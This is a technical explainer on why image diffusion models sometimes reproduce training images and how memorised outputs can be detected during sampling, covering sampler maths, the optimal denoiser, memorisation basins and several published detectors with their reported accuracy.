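# Suppressing memorised outputs during diffusion sampling, and the role of randomness in the sampler

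## How diffusion sampling works and why it can end at a training image

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen use them. Most of the images they produce are new, but occasionally one is a near-duplicate of a training image, which can expose private material or infringe copyright. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes near-identical copies that recur across random seeds when a user enters the training image's caption. Such copies are rare overall. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) cites an extraction study that found 50 memorised training images among 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion.

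Developers can address memorised outputs by changing the training data or the trained weights. They can also leave both alone and intervene while an image is forming, by detecting that a run is heading towards a copy of a training image and changing what happens next. Some of these methods rely on the randomness of sampling, since a second attempt with different random numbers may produce a different image. Others compute a direction in which to push the image and don't need randomness. Distinguishing the two requires some of the arithmetic of sampling and an explanation of why a run would end at a training image.

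### Noise, the denoised estimate and the score

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes an image $x_0$, stored as a list of numbers, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. The network receives the noisy image $x$ and $\sigma$, and training adjusts its weights so that its output, the denoised estimate $D(x;\sigma)$, is as close as possible to $x_0$ in squared error. The estimate is almost the clean image when $\sigma$ is small. When $\sigma$ is large, many different images could have produced $x$, and the estimate is a blurred average of them.

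The denoised estimate also determines a direction. Karras, Aittala and colleagues, in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the relation as

$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = \frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is the gradient of the log-density of noised data, and it points towards where noised images are more common. It equals the difference between the denoised estimate and the current state, divided by the noise variance. Following the score therefore means moving towards the network's current estimate of the finished image. Many networks predict the noise instead of the clean image, but subtraction and rescaling convert either prediction into the other.

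A sampler is the procedure that turns noise into an image by repeated use of the network. It draws an array of pure noise at a high noise level, computes the denoised estimate, moves part of the way towards it, lowers the noise level and repeats. The sequence of partly denoised states is the trajectory. In the notation above the simplest version follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE),

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x-D(x;\sigma)}{\sigma},$$

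from large $\sigma$ down to nearly zero. A single step all the way to zero would land exactly on $D(x;\sigma)$. Samplers take many steps because the early estimates are blurs, and each small move gives the network a slightly cleaner state to work from.

### The DDIM update and its two kinds of randomness

Much of the work on memorisation uses another scaling, in which the image fades as the noise grows. The noised image at step $t$ is $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ brings back the earlier form. The noise level is $\sigma_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, so the noise in $x_t$ has variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The network outputs a noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, and the denoised estimate is

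$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, derived a family of samplers that all run on the same trained network. (Their plain $\alpha_t$ is the quantity written $\bar\alpha_t$ here and in most later papers.) One step reads

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-s_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+s_t\,z_t,$$

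$$s_t=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}.$$

The first term is the denoised estimate, scaled for the next noise level. The second adds back some of the noise the network just estimated. The third is a fresh Gaussian draw $z_t$ of size $s_t$, which the parameter $\eta$ (eta) sets.

With $\eta=0$ the size $s_t$ is zero, so the third term vanishes and the step is deterministic. With $\eta=1$ the variance $s_t^2$ equals $\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$. This is the variance that Bayes' rule gives for the previous state when noise accumulates one independent step at a time. The mean of the step matches as well, so the sampler is the older, stochastic denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Values of $\eta$ between 0 and 1 mix the two. For example, if $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$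 and $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.6$, the next state should carry noise of total variance 0.4, whatever the value of $\eta$. At $\eta=0$ all of that variance comes from noise the network predicted, while at $\eta=1$ about 0.27 comes from predicted noise and 0.13 from new random noise.

Sampling can therefore involve two sources of randomness. The first is the starting noise, the array from which sampling begins, which the random seed fixes. The second is the per-step noise that a stochastic sampler adds along the way. A deterministic sampler, such as DDIM with $\eta=0$, the multistep method PNDM or any ODE solver, uses only the starting noise, so the same model, prompt, settings and seed return the same image every time. Song and colleagues found that with DDIM, images generated from the same starting noise share their broad features even when the number of steps changes, and that 20 steps give a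 result close to that of 1,000. With DDPM, the same starting noise leads to very different images.

The main advantage of the deterministic version is speed. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 50,000 training images, DDIM reached a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 13.36 in ten steps, compared with 41.07 for DDPM. At 1,000 steps the difference was much smaller, with DDIM at 4.04 and DDPM at 4.73, and a DDPM variant with larger per-step noise did best at 3.17. A method for suppressing memorised outputs that works with only one kind of sampler therefore rules out some sensible engineering choices.

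### Latents and prompts

Large text-to-image models use latent diffusion, which runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image called a latent. A separately trained autoencoder produces the latent and can turn it back into pixels. The equations stay the same, with the latent in place of the image, so a sampler steers towards or away from a training latent.

They also take a prompt. During training the developer drops the prompt from a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. At generation time, classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

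$$\epsilon_g=\epsilon_\varnothing+g\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing),\qquad g>1.$$

The difference in brackets is the guidance gap, the change the prompt makes to the prediction. Guidance multiplies this gap by the scale $g$, so the image follows the prompt more closely than it would with the prompted prediction alone. The denoised estimates combine in the same proportions.

### Two tests for a copy

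A memorised output, or copy, is a generated image that reproduces a particular training image closely enough to pass a stated test, and most studies use one of two tests. The copy rate is the share of generated images that pass the test.

Studies of text-to-image models mostly detect copies with SSCD, a neural network that converts each image into a descriptor, a list of numbers intended to change little under edits such as cropping or recolouring. The score is the similarity between two images' descriptors. Many studies count a score above 0.5 as a copy, though this threshold is only a convention. Because the score summarises the whole image, a picture that places a face or logo copied from a training image in a new scene can score below the threshold.

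Studies of small models trained on small datasets mostly identify copies by a ratio of distances. A generated image counts as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. Gu and colleagues adopt this criterion from earlier work, reasoning that the factor of one third agrees well with what people judge to be memorised. However, the test misses some copies. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect reproduction is equally close to both, so the ratio is near one and the image is not counted as a copy. This matters because duplicated images are among the most likely to be memorised. Shifting an image slightly or mirroring it also increases the pixel distance, and Gu and colleagues turned off data augmentation in their experiments to avoid such ambiguity.

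The ratio test also does not require the output to be close to any training image in absolute terms. Suppose the training set is two points on a line, at −1 and +1. An output at 0.6 is 0.4 from one and 1.6 from the other, so it counts as a copy of +1, as would any output between 0.5 and 1. The test works better on images, which have thousands of dimensions, but copy rates measured in the two ways are not interchangeable, and both depend on having the right training images to compare against.

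### The best possible denoiser can only return training images

A network that did its training task perfectly would produce only copies of its training images. Gu and colleagues give the full derivation, which is short.

Fix a noise level $\sigma$ and a training set $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Training picks an image at random and adds noise, so the probability density of arriving at a state $x$ from image $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. At that state the expected squared error of an output $D$ is, up to a constant factor,

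$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\|D-x_i\|^2 .$$

This is a convex function of $D$. Setting its gradient to zero gives the minimum:

$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(x,\sigma)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(x,\sigma)=\frac{\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)} .$$

The empirical optimal denoiser is a weighted average of the training images, where each image's weight is the probability that the noisy input was made from it. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) explain in *Beyond Sample Copying* that at very high noise every weight tends to $1/N$, so the estimate approaches the mean of the dataset. As the noise vanishes, all the weight goes to the nearest training image, and the estimate becomes that image.

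The two training points at −1 and +1 make the change visible. Put the current state at 0.2, slightly nearer to +1. The weight on +1 works out as $1/(1+e^{-0.4/\sigma^2})$:

| Noise level σ | Weight on +1 | Denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | above 0.9999 | above 0.999 |

A deterministic run lowers the noise level in three steps, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.2 to 0, and the state moves from 0.200 to 0.199 to 0.476 to 1.000. At noise level 1, the denoised estimate is almost equal to the state, so the score is close to zero and the sampler hardly moves. At 0.5, the score clearly pulls the state towards 1, and at 0.2 the endpoint is settled. A run that starts at −0.2 mirrors this and ends at −1.

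With real images, the weights collapse onto a single training image even when there is too much noise for a person to recognise it. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) computed the average largest weight for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. It reached about 0.95 near $\sigma=2.25$, where the noise is larger than the entire range of the pixels. The weights depend on the distance between whole images, which adds up over 3,072 pixel values, so pixels that each carry very little information can together identify the image.

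### Why the optimum copies under any sampler

Gu and colleagues analyse the final sampling step at this optimum for both kinds of sampler. An ODE solver's last step, from a tiny noise level to zero, returns the weighted average. As that noise level shrinks, the weights concentrate on the nearest training image, so the solver returns that image.

A stochastic solver discretises a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which has a noise term and a correspondingly stronger pull along the score. Its last step returns twice the weighted average, minus the current state, plus a noise term that goes to zero with the noise level. The argument assumes that the run converges as the last step shrinks, so that the states before and after the step approach the same value $z$. In this limit the weighted average becomes the nearest training image $x_m$, which gives $z=2x_m-z$ and hence $z=x_m$.

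A more general argument leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reverse processes, from the pure ODE to processes with any chosen amount of injected noise. Processes that inject more noise also move the sample more strongly along the score to compensate, so with the exact score they all have the same distribution of states at every noise level. If the score is that of the noised training set, the distribution at zero noise is the training set, however much noise is injected. The paper also proves memorisation directly for the ODE.

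Random noise added early in the run can still change which training point comes out, but at the optimum it cannot produce anything other than a training point. In the two-point example, the deterministic sampler takes every positive state to +1 and every negative state to −1. With an exact stochastic sampler, the chance of finishing at +1 equals the weight in the table. From a state of 0.2, that chance is 60% at noise level 1 and more than 99.99% at noise level 0.2.

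### Why real networks stop short, and how prompts bring them back

Real models generate new images, so they must miss this optimum. To measure by how much, Gu and colleagues trained EDM-type networks (the design of Karras and colleagues) on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual length, and applied the ratio test to 10,000 outputs from each. The copy rate was 92% with 1,000 training images, 61% with 2,000 and 9% with 5,000. A network trained on all 50,000 produced no detectable copies. When the channel multiplier, which sets the network's width, was raised from 128 to 320, the largest training set that gave a 90% copy rate grew from about 1,000 images to about 5,000.

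Part of the explanation is capacity. The optimal function may lie outside what a given network can represent, and since the training problem is not convex in the network's weights, optimisation may never find it even when it does lie within reach. Kaiser and Kollmann model the resulting error as a blur of width $\delta$ over the training points, which gives the denoiser

$$D_\delta(x;\sigma)=\frac{\delta^2x+\sigma^2D^*(x;\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\sigma^2+\delta^2 .$$

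In the two-point example with the state at 0.2, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the denoised estimate is 0.25 instead of almost exactly 1. The imperfect denoiser leaves the state roughly where it was, so the run can end at a point that isn't in the training set.

Dodson and colleagues add a geometric reason, which applies especially at low noise. In high dimensions, the noised versions of an image lie in a thin shell around it, with a radius proportional to $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the shells are tiny and do not touch. Training then constrains the network only within the shells, so infinitely many functions minimise the loss but behave quite differently between them. The perfect denoiser would send every point in that space to its nearest training image, but training does not force a network to do so.

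A model that misses the optimum can still be biased towards its training set. The networks that Kaiser and Kollmann examined reconstruct noised training images better than noised validation images, and the gap is largest at intermediate noise levels. As training continues, the denoised estimates along their sampling trajectories become more biased towards the training data, whether or not sampling ends in a verbatim copy. Neither copy test would detect this bias.

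A large dataset also protects less against copying when the model is conditioned on a prompt or label. The optimal conditional denoiser averages only over the training images that have the given label. If only one image has that label, its weight is 1 at every noise level, and the best denoised estimate is that image from the first step. Gu and colleagues tested this extreme case by giving each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, and the copy rate rose from zero to more than 65%. They saw a smaller effect when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs: 47% of outputs were copies when the prompts named the class of the image, against 22% when every image had the same prompt. With 2,000 photographs, both figures were below 1%. A distinctive caption in a web-scale dataset is in effect a nearly unique label, which helps explain how a model trained on billions of images can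 copy a few of them so reliably.

Guidance then enlarges the effect. Kim and colleagues analyse the first sampling step for a prompt whose training image $x^*$ the model has learned very well. The prediction without the prompt sees only noise, so its denoised estimate is close to the mean $\mu$ of the training data. The prediction with the prompt already gives $x^*$. Guidance combines them into roughly

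$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu),$$

which overshoots the training image by a factor of $g$. With the mean at 0, the memorised image at +1 and a guidance scale of 7.5, the first guided estimate is 7.5. The sampler moves towards it, and both predictions at the next step start from a state that already leans towards the training image. The prompt thus reaches even the prediction made without it.

At the last step the same algebra gives the error of the finished image. Write $\hat x_c$ and $\hat x_\varnothing$ for the denoised estimates with and without the prompt. Then

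$$x_0-x^*=(\hat x_c-x^*)+(g-1)(\hat x_c-\hat x_\varnothing).$$

The output is a copy if both estimates have converged to $x^*$. If they only match each other, the second term vanishes but the first may not, and the output can be an ordinary picture. A small guidance gap late in a run is therefore weak evidence of copying on its own.

The theorem behind the first-step result assumes ideal predictions. It states that the probability that the prompted estimate misses $x^*$ by more than a distance $r$ is at most the training loss on that pair, divided by $r^2$ and multiplied by $(1-\bar\alpha_T)/\bar\alpha_T$, where $T$ is the noisiest step. If $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.005, the multiplier is 199, so the bound is below 1 only when the loss is less than about $r^2/200$. The theorem is therefore informative for strongly memorised pairs but not for borderline ones.

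### Medium noise decides the outcome

A trained network departs from the optimum by different amounts at different noise levels. To find where along the trajectory the copy takes shape, Dodson and colleagues switched networks partway through sampling. They used two EDM networks, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and one on all 50,000, sampled both with a deterministic ODE solver, and applied the ratio test to 256 images per condition. Each swapped run used one network for all but one range of noise levels, and the other network for that range.

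| Range where the other network took over | Copy rate, 1,000-image network as base | Copy rate, 50,000-image network as base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Large noise (σ above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium noise (σ from 0.14 to 8.4) | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Small noise (σ below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing the copying network only at medium noise removed every detected copy, and using it only at medium noise restored the full rate of copying. Swapping networks only at high or low noise made almost no difference. The result is causal because the experimenters changed one part of the run and held the rest fixed. The exact limits of the medium range are less certain, because the paper gives them as 0.14 to 8.4 beside these results and as 0.06 to 5.3 in its appendix. The range is also wide, covering seven or eight of the 18 sampling steps, and a swap over just the four steps with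 the highest predicted risk had only a partial effect. These experiments used small images and models without prompts.

Below a noise level of 0.3, the optimal denoiser turns practically any noised test image into a training image, but the network trained on 1,000 images hardly ever does so at very low noise. Even at its worst, for noise levels between about 1 and 5, the network does so in one step for only 26% of test images, yet 92% of its full runs end in copies. According to Dodson and colleagues, this happens because both conditions for memorisation hold at medium noise, where the weights already favour a single training image and the shells around the training images have grown large enough to cover the places a sampler visits. The network therefore learns to pull towards training images in the regions that trajectories pass through. By the time the noise is low, the state is already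 close to a training image, and ordinary denoising completes the copy. Consistent with this explanation, leaving out noise levels from 1 to 5 when training on 2,000 pictures of cars cut the copy rate from 78.8% to 0.7%.

If a correction during sampling starts only once the picture is recognisable, it may therefore be too late to change the outcome.

### Memorisation basins

The idea of a deadline has a formal version. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, start from a fixed deterministic sampler, whose step from one state to the next is a function $F_k$, and allow an adversary to push the state after each remaining step:

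$$x_{k-1}=F_k(x_k)+u_k,\qquad \|u_k\|\le\delta .$$

The memorisation basin at a given step is the set of states from which every permitted sequence of small pushes ends in a copy of a training image. From any state outside the basin, at least one such sequence avoids a copy, although it may be hard to find.

Basins are absorbing, meaning that a trajectory that enters one stays in it under any permitted pushes. If it could escape from some later state, the pushes that led to that state followed by the escape would also be an escape from the earlier state, which contradicts the definition. Whether a state is in a basin depends on the sampler, the schedule of steps, the test for a copy and the bound $\delta$. Permitting larger pushes shrinks the basin, so it is meaningful to say that a run can no longer be saved only for a given size of push.

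The two-point example here uses the optimal denoiser, the ratio test, pushes of at most 0.3, and three steps that take the noise level from 1 to 0.5 to 0.2 to 0. At noise level 1, the basin consists of the states more than about 0.45 from zero. This threshold falls to 0.13 at noise level 0.5 and to 0.04 at noise level 0.2. A run that starts with a state of 0.2 is therefore outside the basin, and well-chosen pushes can still steer it to finish at zero, halfway between the two training points. Without a push in the first step, its state is 0.199 at noise level 0.5. The state has barely changed, but it is now inside the larger basin, and no sequence of pushes of at most 0.3 can prevent a copy.

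Such exact boundaries are not available for trained networks, because checking whether a state lies inside one would mean trying every possible sequence of pushes. On a model trained with 4,096 face photographs, Jaziri and colleagues found that bounded adversarial pushes gradually became less able to turn memorised trajectories away from the copy as sampling went on. Unlike those pushes, the noise a stochastic sampler adds at each step is not aimed and has no fixed limit on its size.

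## Detecting memorisation while an image is being generated

Memorisation must be detected during sampling because correcting every run would also alter ordinary images, and little can be done with a finished memorised image except discard it. The most direct method compares the denoised estimate with the training images, but the operator must then store and search them. Other detectors need no reference set because they compute a number from the network's predictions and flag the run when that number is unusual.

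Most studies test detectors on a list of prompts known to produce copies and a list of ordinary prompts, and report two figures. The first is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random memorised prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The second is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, called the detection rate below. This is the share of memorised prompts flagged when the threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary prompts are flagged.

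### The size of the guidance gap

With an ordinary prompt, changing the seed changes the picture, while keeping the seed and changing the prompt often preserves the layout and colours. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, observed that memorised prompts behave differently. Every starting noise leads to the same picture, which suggests that the prompt has an unusually strong influence on the prediction. They measure this influence as the average length of the guidance gap over $T$ sampling steps:

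$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right\|_2 .$$

A large $d$ indicates memorisation. The formula for the denoised estimate explains why, because it turns the gap into

$$\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;(\hat x_\varnothing-\hat x_c).$$

At the first step, a memorised prompt already moves the estimate of the final image from the mean of the data to one training image. An ordinary prompt moves it less, to a blurred average of the many images that fit the prompt. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.005$, the difference between the estimates is multiplied by only 0.07 in the noise predictions, so it is much smaller there.

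Computing the signal takes almost no extra work, since classifier-free guidance already computes both predictions. Wen and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 memorised prompts, whose outputs had an SSCD score above 0.7 against the training image. The 2,000 comparison prompts, which they assumed were not memorised, came from web captions, photograph captions, a gallery of user prompts and random strings. With one seed and only the first of 50 DDIM steps, the AUC was 0.960 and the detection rate was 76%, and the computation took 0.2 seconds. Averaging over the first ten steps raised the detection rate to 94%, and continuing to the end did not raise it further. An older method, which generates many images and checks whether they resemble each other, had a detection rate of 53% with 32 images and took 79 seconds.

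The guidance gap is a weaker signal of partial copying. Some prompts on the list reproduce the composition of a training image in different colours or a different style, and these prompts had somewhat smaller gaps than those that return the exact image. A threshold suited to exact copies can therefore miss partial ones.

### Sharpness of the density

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) gives a geometric account of the same signal. A memorised image forms a narrow, isolated peak in the density that the network has learned. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, describes how steeply the density falls away in each direction. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers, so its Hessian has about 268 million entries, far too many to compute during sampling. For a Gaussian density,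 the expected squared length of the score equals the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so the score's length can be used instead of the full matrix.

The guidance gap has a similar interpretation. Suppose that the densities with and without the prompt are Gaussians with the same centre and the same axes. Let $a_i$ be the curvature along axis $i$ without the prompt and $b_i$ the curvature with it, where curvature means one divided by the variance. Averaged over states from the prompted density, the squared gap between the two scores is

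$$\sum_i\frac{(b_i-a_i)^2}{b_i}.$$

The gap therefore measures how much the prompt sharpens the density. If the centres differ, as they do at the first step, the gap also includes a term that grows with the distance between them.

At high noise, the density is almost equally curved in every direction. Jeon and colleagues amplify the small differences by multiplying the score gap by the difference between the two Hessians, which changes the sum to $\sum_i (b_i-a_i)^4/b_i$. Suppose an ordinary prompt raises the curvature along an axis from 1 to 1.1, and a memorised prompt raises it from 1 to 1.5. The squared gap is then about 18 times larger for the memorised prompt than for the ordinary one, and the weighted version is about 460 times larger.

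The calculation does not require the full matrix, but it requires differentiating through the network. Jeon and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) reports that the calculation took 5.4 seconds for ten prompts with one seed, compared with 0.4 seconds for the plain gap.

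### Anisotropy at low noise

Asthana and Belagiannis argue that vector lengths become less informative as the noise falls. Near the end of sampling, the density becomes anisotropic: steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A length combines all directions, so it may not stand out even when the density has a sharp peak along some of them. They therefore add a signal based on direction. Late in a memorised run, the predictions with and without the prompt should point to the same training image, so the guidance vector should be nearly parallel to the unprompted score.

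Their metric is a weighted sum of the cosine of the angle between these two vectors at almost zero noise and the length of the gap at maximum noise. Both terms use the same array of starting noise and require no sampling steps. The network processes this array at both noise levels, with and without the prompt. This took 1.1 seconds for ten prompts.

With this shortcut, the metric gives the network pure noise labelled as almost clean, whereas the theorem behind the alignment signal assumes a state near a peak that the two densities share. Support for the metric is therefore mainly empirical.

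The same caution applies to the argument that lengths fail at low noise, because the test behind it also used pure noise as the input. Asthana and Belagiannis found that the divergence between the gap's distributions for memorised and ordinary prompts fell from 0.166 at the high-noise setting to 0.022 at the low-noise one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, instead measured the gap during real 1,000-step DDPM sampling runs with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its AUC rose from 0.937 at the first step to 0.972 at the last, and its detection rate from 77% to 91%. The gap may shrink during a run and still be larger for memorised prompts than for ordinary ones at the same step.

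### The size of each sampling step

When Stable Diffusion uses the PNDM sampler, its copies of training images sometimes look broken, with oversharpened edges or damaged textures. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to excessively large steps. Guidance multiplies the gap between the predictions made with and without the prompt, so a large gap moves the latent further than usual. PNDM combines the current prediction with three earlier ones, so an excessive step also affects later steps.

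Their detector measures the length of the update $\delta_t=z_t-z_{t+1}$, where $z_t$ is the latent and the step index counts down to the finished image. It compares this length with ordinary runs at the same step:

$$Z_t=\left|\frac{\|\delta_t\|_2-m_t}{\mathrm{sd}_t}\right|.$$

Here $m_t$ and $\mathrm{sd}_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the update length over 50 generations from ordinary prompts. If ordinary updates at a given step have a mean length of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an update of length 12 has a z-score of 4. The score of a run is its largest z-score over the steps checked.

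The sampler already holds both latents, so the calculation adds no network evaluations. The reference values depend on the step sizes and the guidance scale, so an operator who changes either should measure them again. With eight seeds, the choice between DDIM and PNDM changed the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points, even though DDIM copies usually look clean. Both samplers are deterministic, so the detector does not depend on per-step noise.

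### How the detectors compare on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The table gives the AUC, followed by the detection rate at 1% false positives. Both tests use 500 memorised and 500 ordinary prompts, but the ordinary prompts differ between the tests. With four seeds, the detector averages its signal over four generations from the same prompt.

| Test | Signal | Steps used | One seed | Four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
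| Jeon and colleagues | Guidance gap | First | 0.976 / 89.6% | 0.992 / 94.4% |
| Jeon and colleagues | Hessian-weighted gap | First | 0.987 / 90.8% | 0.998 / 98.2% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis, same prompts | Gap plus alignment | None | 0.994 / 93.5% | 0.999 / 98.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Guidance gap | First three | 0.988 / 91.6% | 0.996 / 97.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Hessian-weighted gap | First | 0.978 / 84.8% | 0.998 / 98.2% |
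| Huang and colleagues | Update z-score | First three | 0.988 / 92.2% | 0.996 / 97.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Update z-score | All | 0.986 / 90.4% | 0.998 / 98.0% |

Huang and colleagues also tested the entropy of the network's attention to the words of the prompt, which detected only 62% with one seed. The other signals perform too similarly to rank with confidence. With 500 ordinary prompts, a false-positive rate of 1% means five prompts, so a few unusual captions determine each threshold. Detection rates for the same signal vary more between tests than rates for different signals vary within one test. The guidance gap at the first step, for example, detected 76% in Wen and colleagues' test, 90% in Jeon and colleagues' test and 77% in the DDPM test. Per-step noise cannot explain the low figure for DDPM, because the sampler has not yet added any at that point. The choice of prompts and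 implementation details are more likely causes.

The near-perfect scores also come from a small set of known cases. The studies take their memorised prompts from the same published list of prompts already known to produce copies. Memorised prompts that nobody has discovered are missing from the list and may give weaker signals. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, for which the list has 219 prompts, the detection rate with one seed fell to 74% for both the plain and the Hessian-weighted gap, and to 79% with alignment added. Many of the ordinary prompts come from different sources than the memorised captions, so some of the separation could reflect differences in wording.

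Even a 1% false-positive rate is high if memorised prompts are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a memorised prompt. In a million requests, a detector that catches 95% of memorised prompts would find 95 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An operator could accept this if the correction barely changed an ordinary image, but not if each alarm blocked a request.

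### Signals for models without prompts

The guidance gap, its Hessian-weighted version and the alignment signal all compare predictions with and without a prompt, so they do not apply to unconditional models. The update z-score can be computed without a prompt, but Huang and colleagues explain it through guidance and tested it on a model with prompts, so whether it works without guidance is an open question.

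Jaziri and colleagues use the Jacobian of the noise prediction, the matrix that describes how the prediction changes when the state changes slightly. Near an isolated training image $x_i$, the ideal noise prediction is $(x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. A small change to the state in any direction then changes the prediction by the same factor, because the network treats every departure from that image as noise. Near an ordinary image, some changes lead to other plausible images, and the prediction responds less to them. The effective rank summarises this difference. If $\lambda_i$ are the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure its response in different directions, it equals

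$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.4. A memorised image should therefore have an unusually high effective rank. Computing every singular value is slow, so Jaziri and colleagues replace the sum of the values with the trace of the matrix and estimate both parts of the fraction from one or two random vectors. The estimate takes about 71 milliseconds with DDIM, compared with 41 seconds for a detector that computes full Jacobians at nine points along the run.

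They tested the method on 1,000 runs of their unconditional face-photograph model and obtained an AUC of 0.956. A threshold chosen on separate runs detected 90% of copies and falsely flagged 11% of other images. For a rectified-flow model, which learns to predict the velocity from noise to data instead of the noise, the AUC fell to 0.870 and the threshold detected only 40% of copies. The detector runs once, after generation has finished, so it can identify an output to reject or regenerate but cannot guide the sampler during generation.

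Kim, Park and colleagues propose using the size of the score at the end of sampling, which also requires no prompt when assessing a whole network. Near a training image, the ideal score grows without limit as the noise vanishes. A network that has memorised its data must reproduce this growth, so the absence of large scores at the end of sampling is evidence against memorisation, although large scores alone do not prove it. For individual images from Stable Diffusion, they subtract the squared length of an unprompted vector from that of a guided one, which does require a prompt. On the last DDPM step, this gave an AUC of 0.982 and a detection rate of 90.5%, about the same rate as the plain gap.

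### Repeated checks and false alarms

Checking at every step lets a detector raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but it also gives an ordinary run more chances to trigger a false one. If the detector had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 18 independent checks, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

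Huang and colleagues acknowledge this effect for their largest z-score, but argue that it does not affect how well the detector separates memorised runs from ordinary ones, because it raises the scores of both. This does not show how a fixed threshold would behave during sampling. They set their thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on the ordinary reference set, but with 50 reference generations, a single false alarm is a 2% rate.

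Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, control the false-alarm rate for the entire run. They use a deterministic 18-step sampler and an unconditional CIFAR-10 model whose training data include 100 images with 50 extra copies each. At every step they measure one of two signals. One is the trace of the network's Jacobian, which is related to the sharpness of the density. The other is spikiness, which measures how unevenly the channels of an internal layer respond. A small recurrent network uses the signal's history to estimate the probability that the run will end in a copy.

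They then choose a threshold by conformal calibration, a method that ranks a new case among past cases of the same kind:

1. Generate runs that do not end in copies, and keep them out of the training of the recurrent network.
2. Record the highest probability that each run reaches at any step.
3. Sort these maxima and choose the threshold by rank. With 383 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 365th smallest value.
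4. During a new run, raise an alarm the first time the probability exceeds the threshold.

If the new run is an ordinary one from the same model and sampler, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 384 possible ranks. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 19 in 384, just under 5%. This figure covers all 18 checks together because step 2 takes the maximum over the run. The calculation does not require the steps to be independent or the scores to follow a particular distribution.

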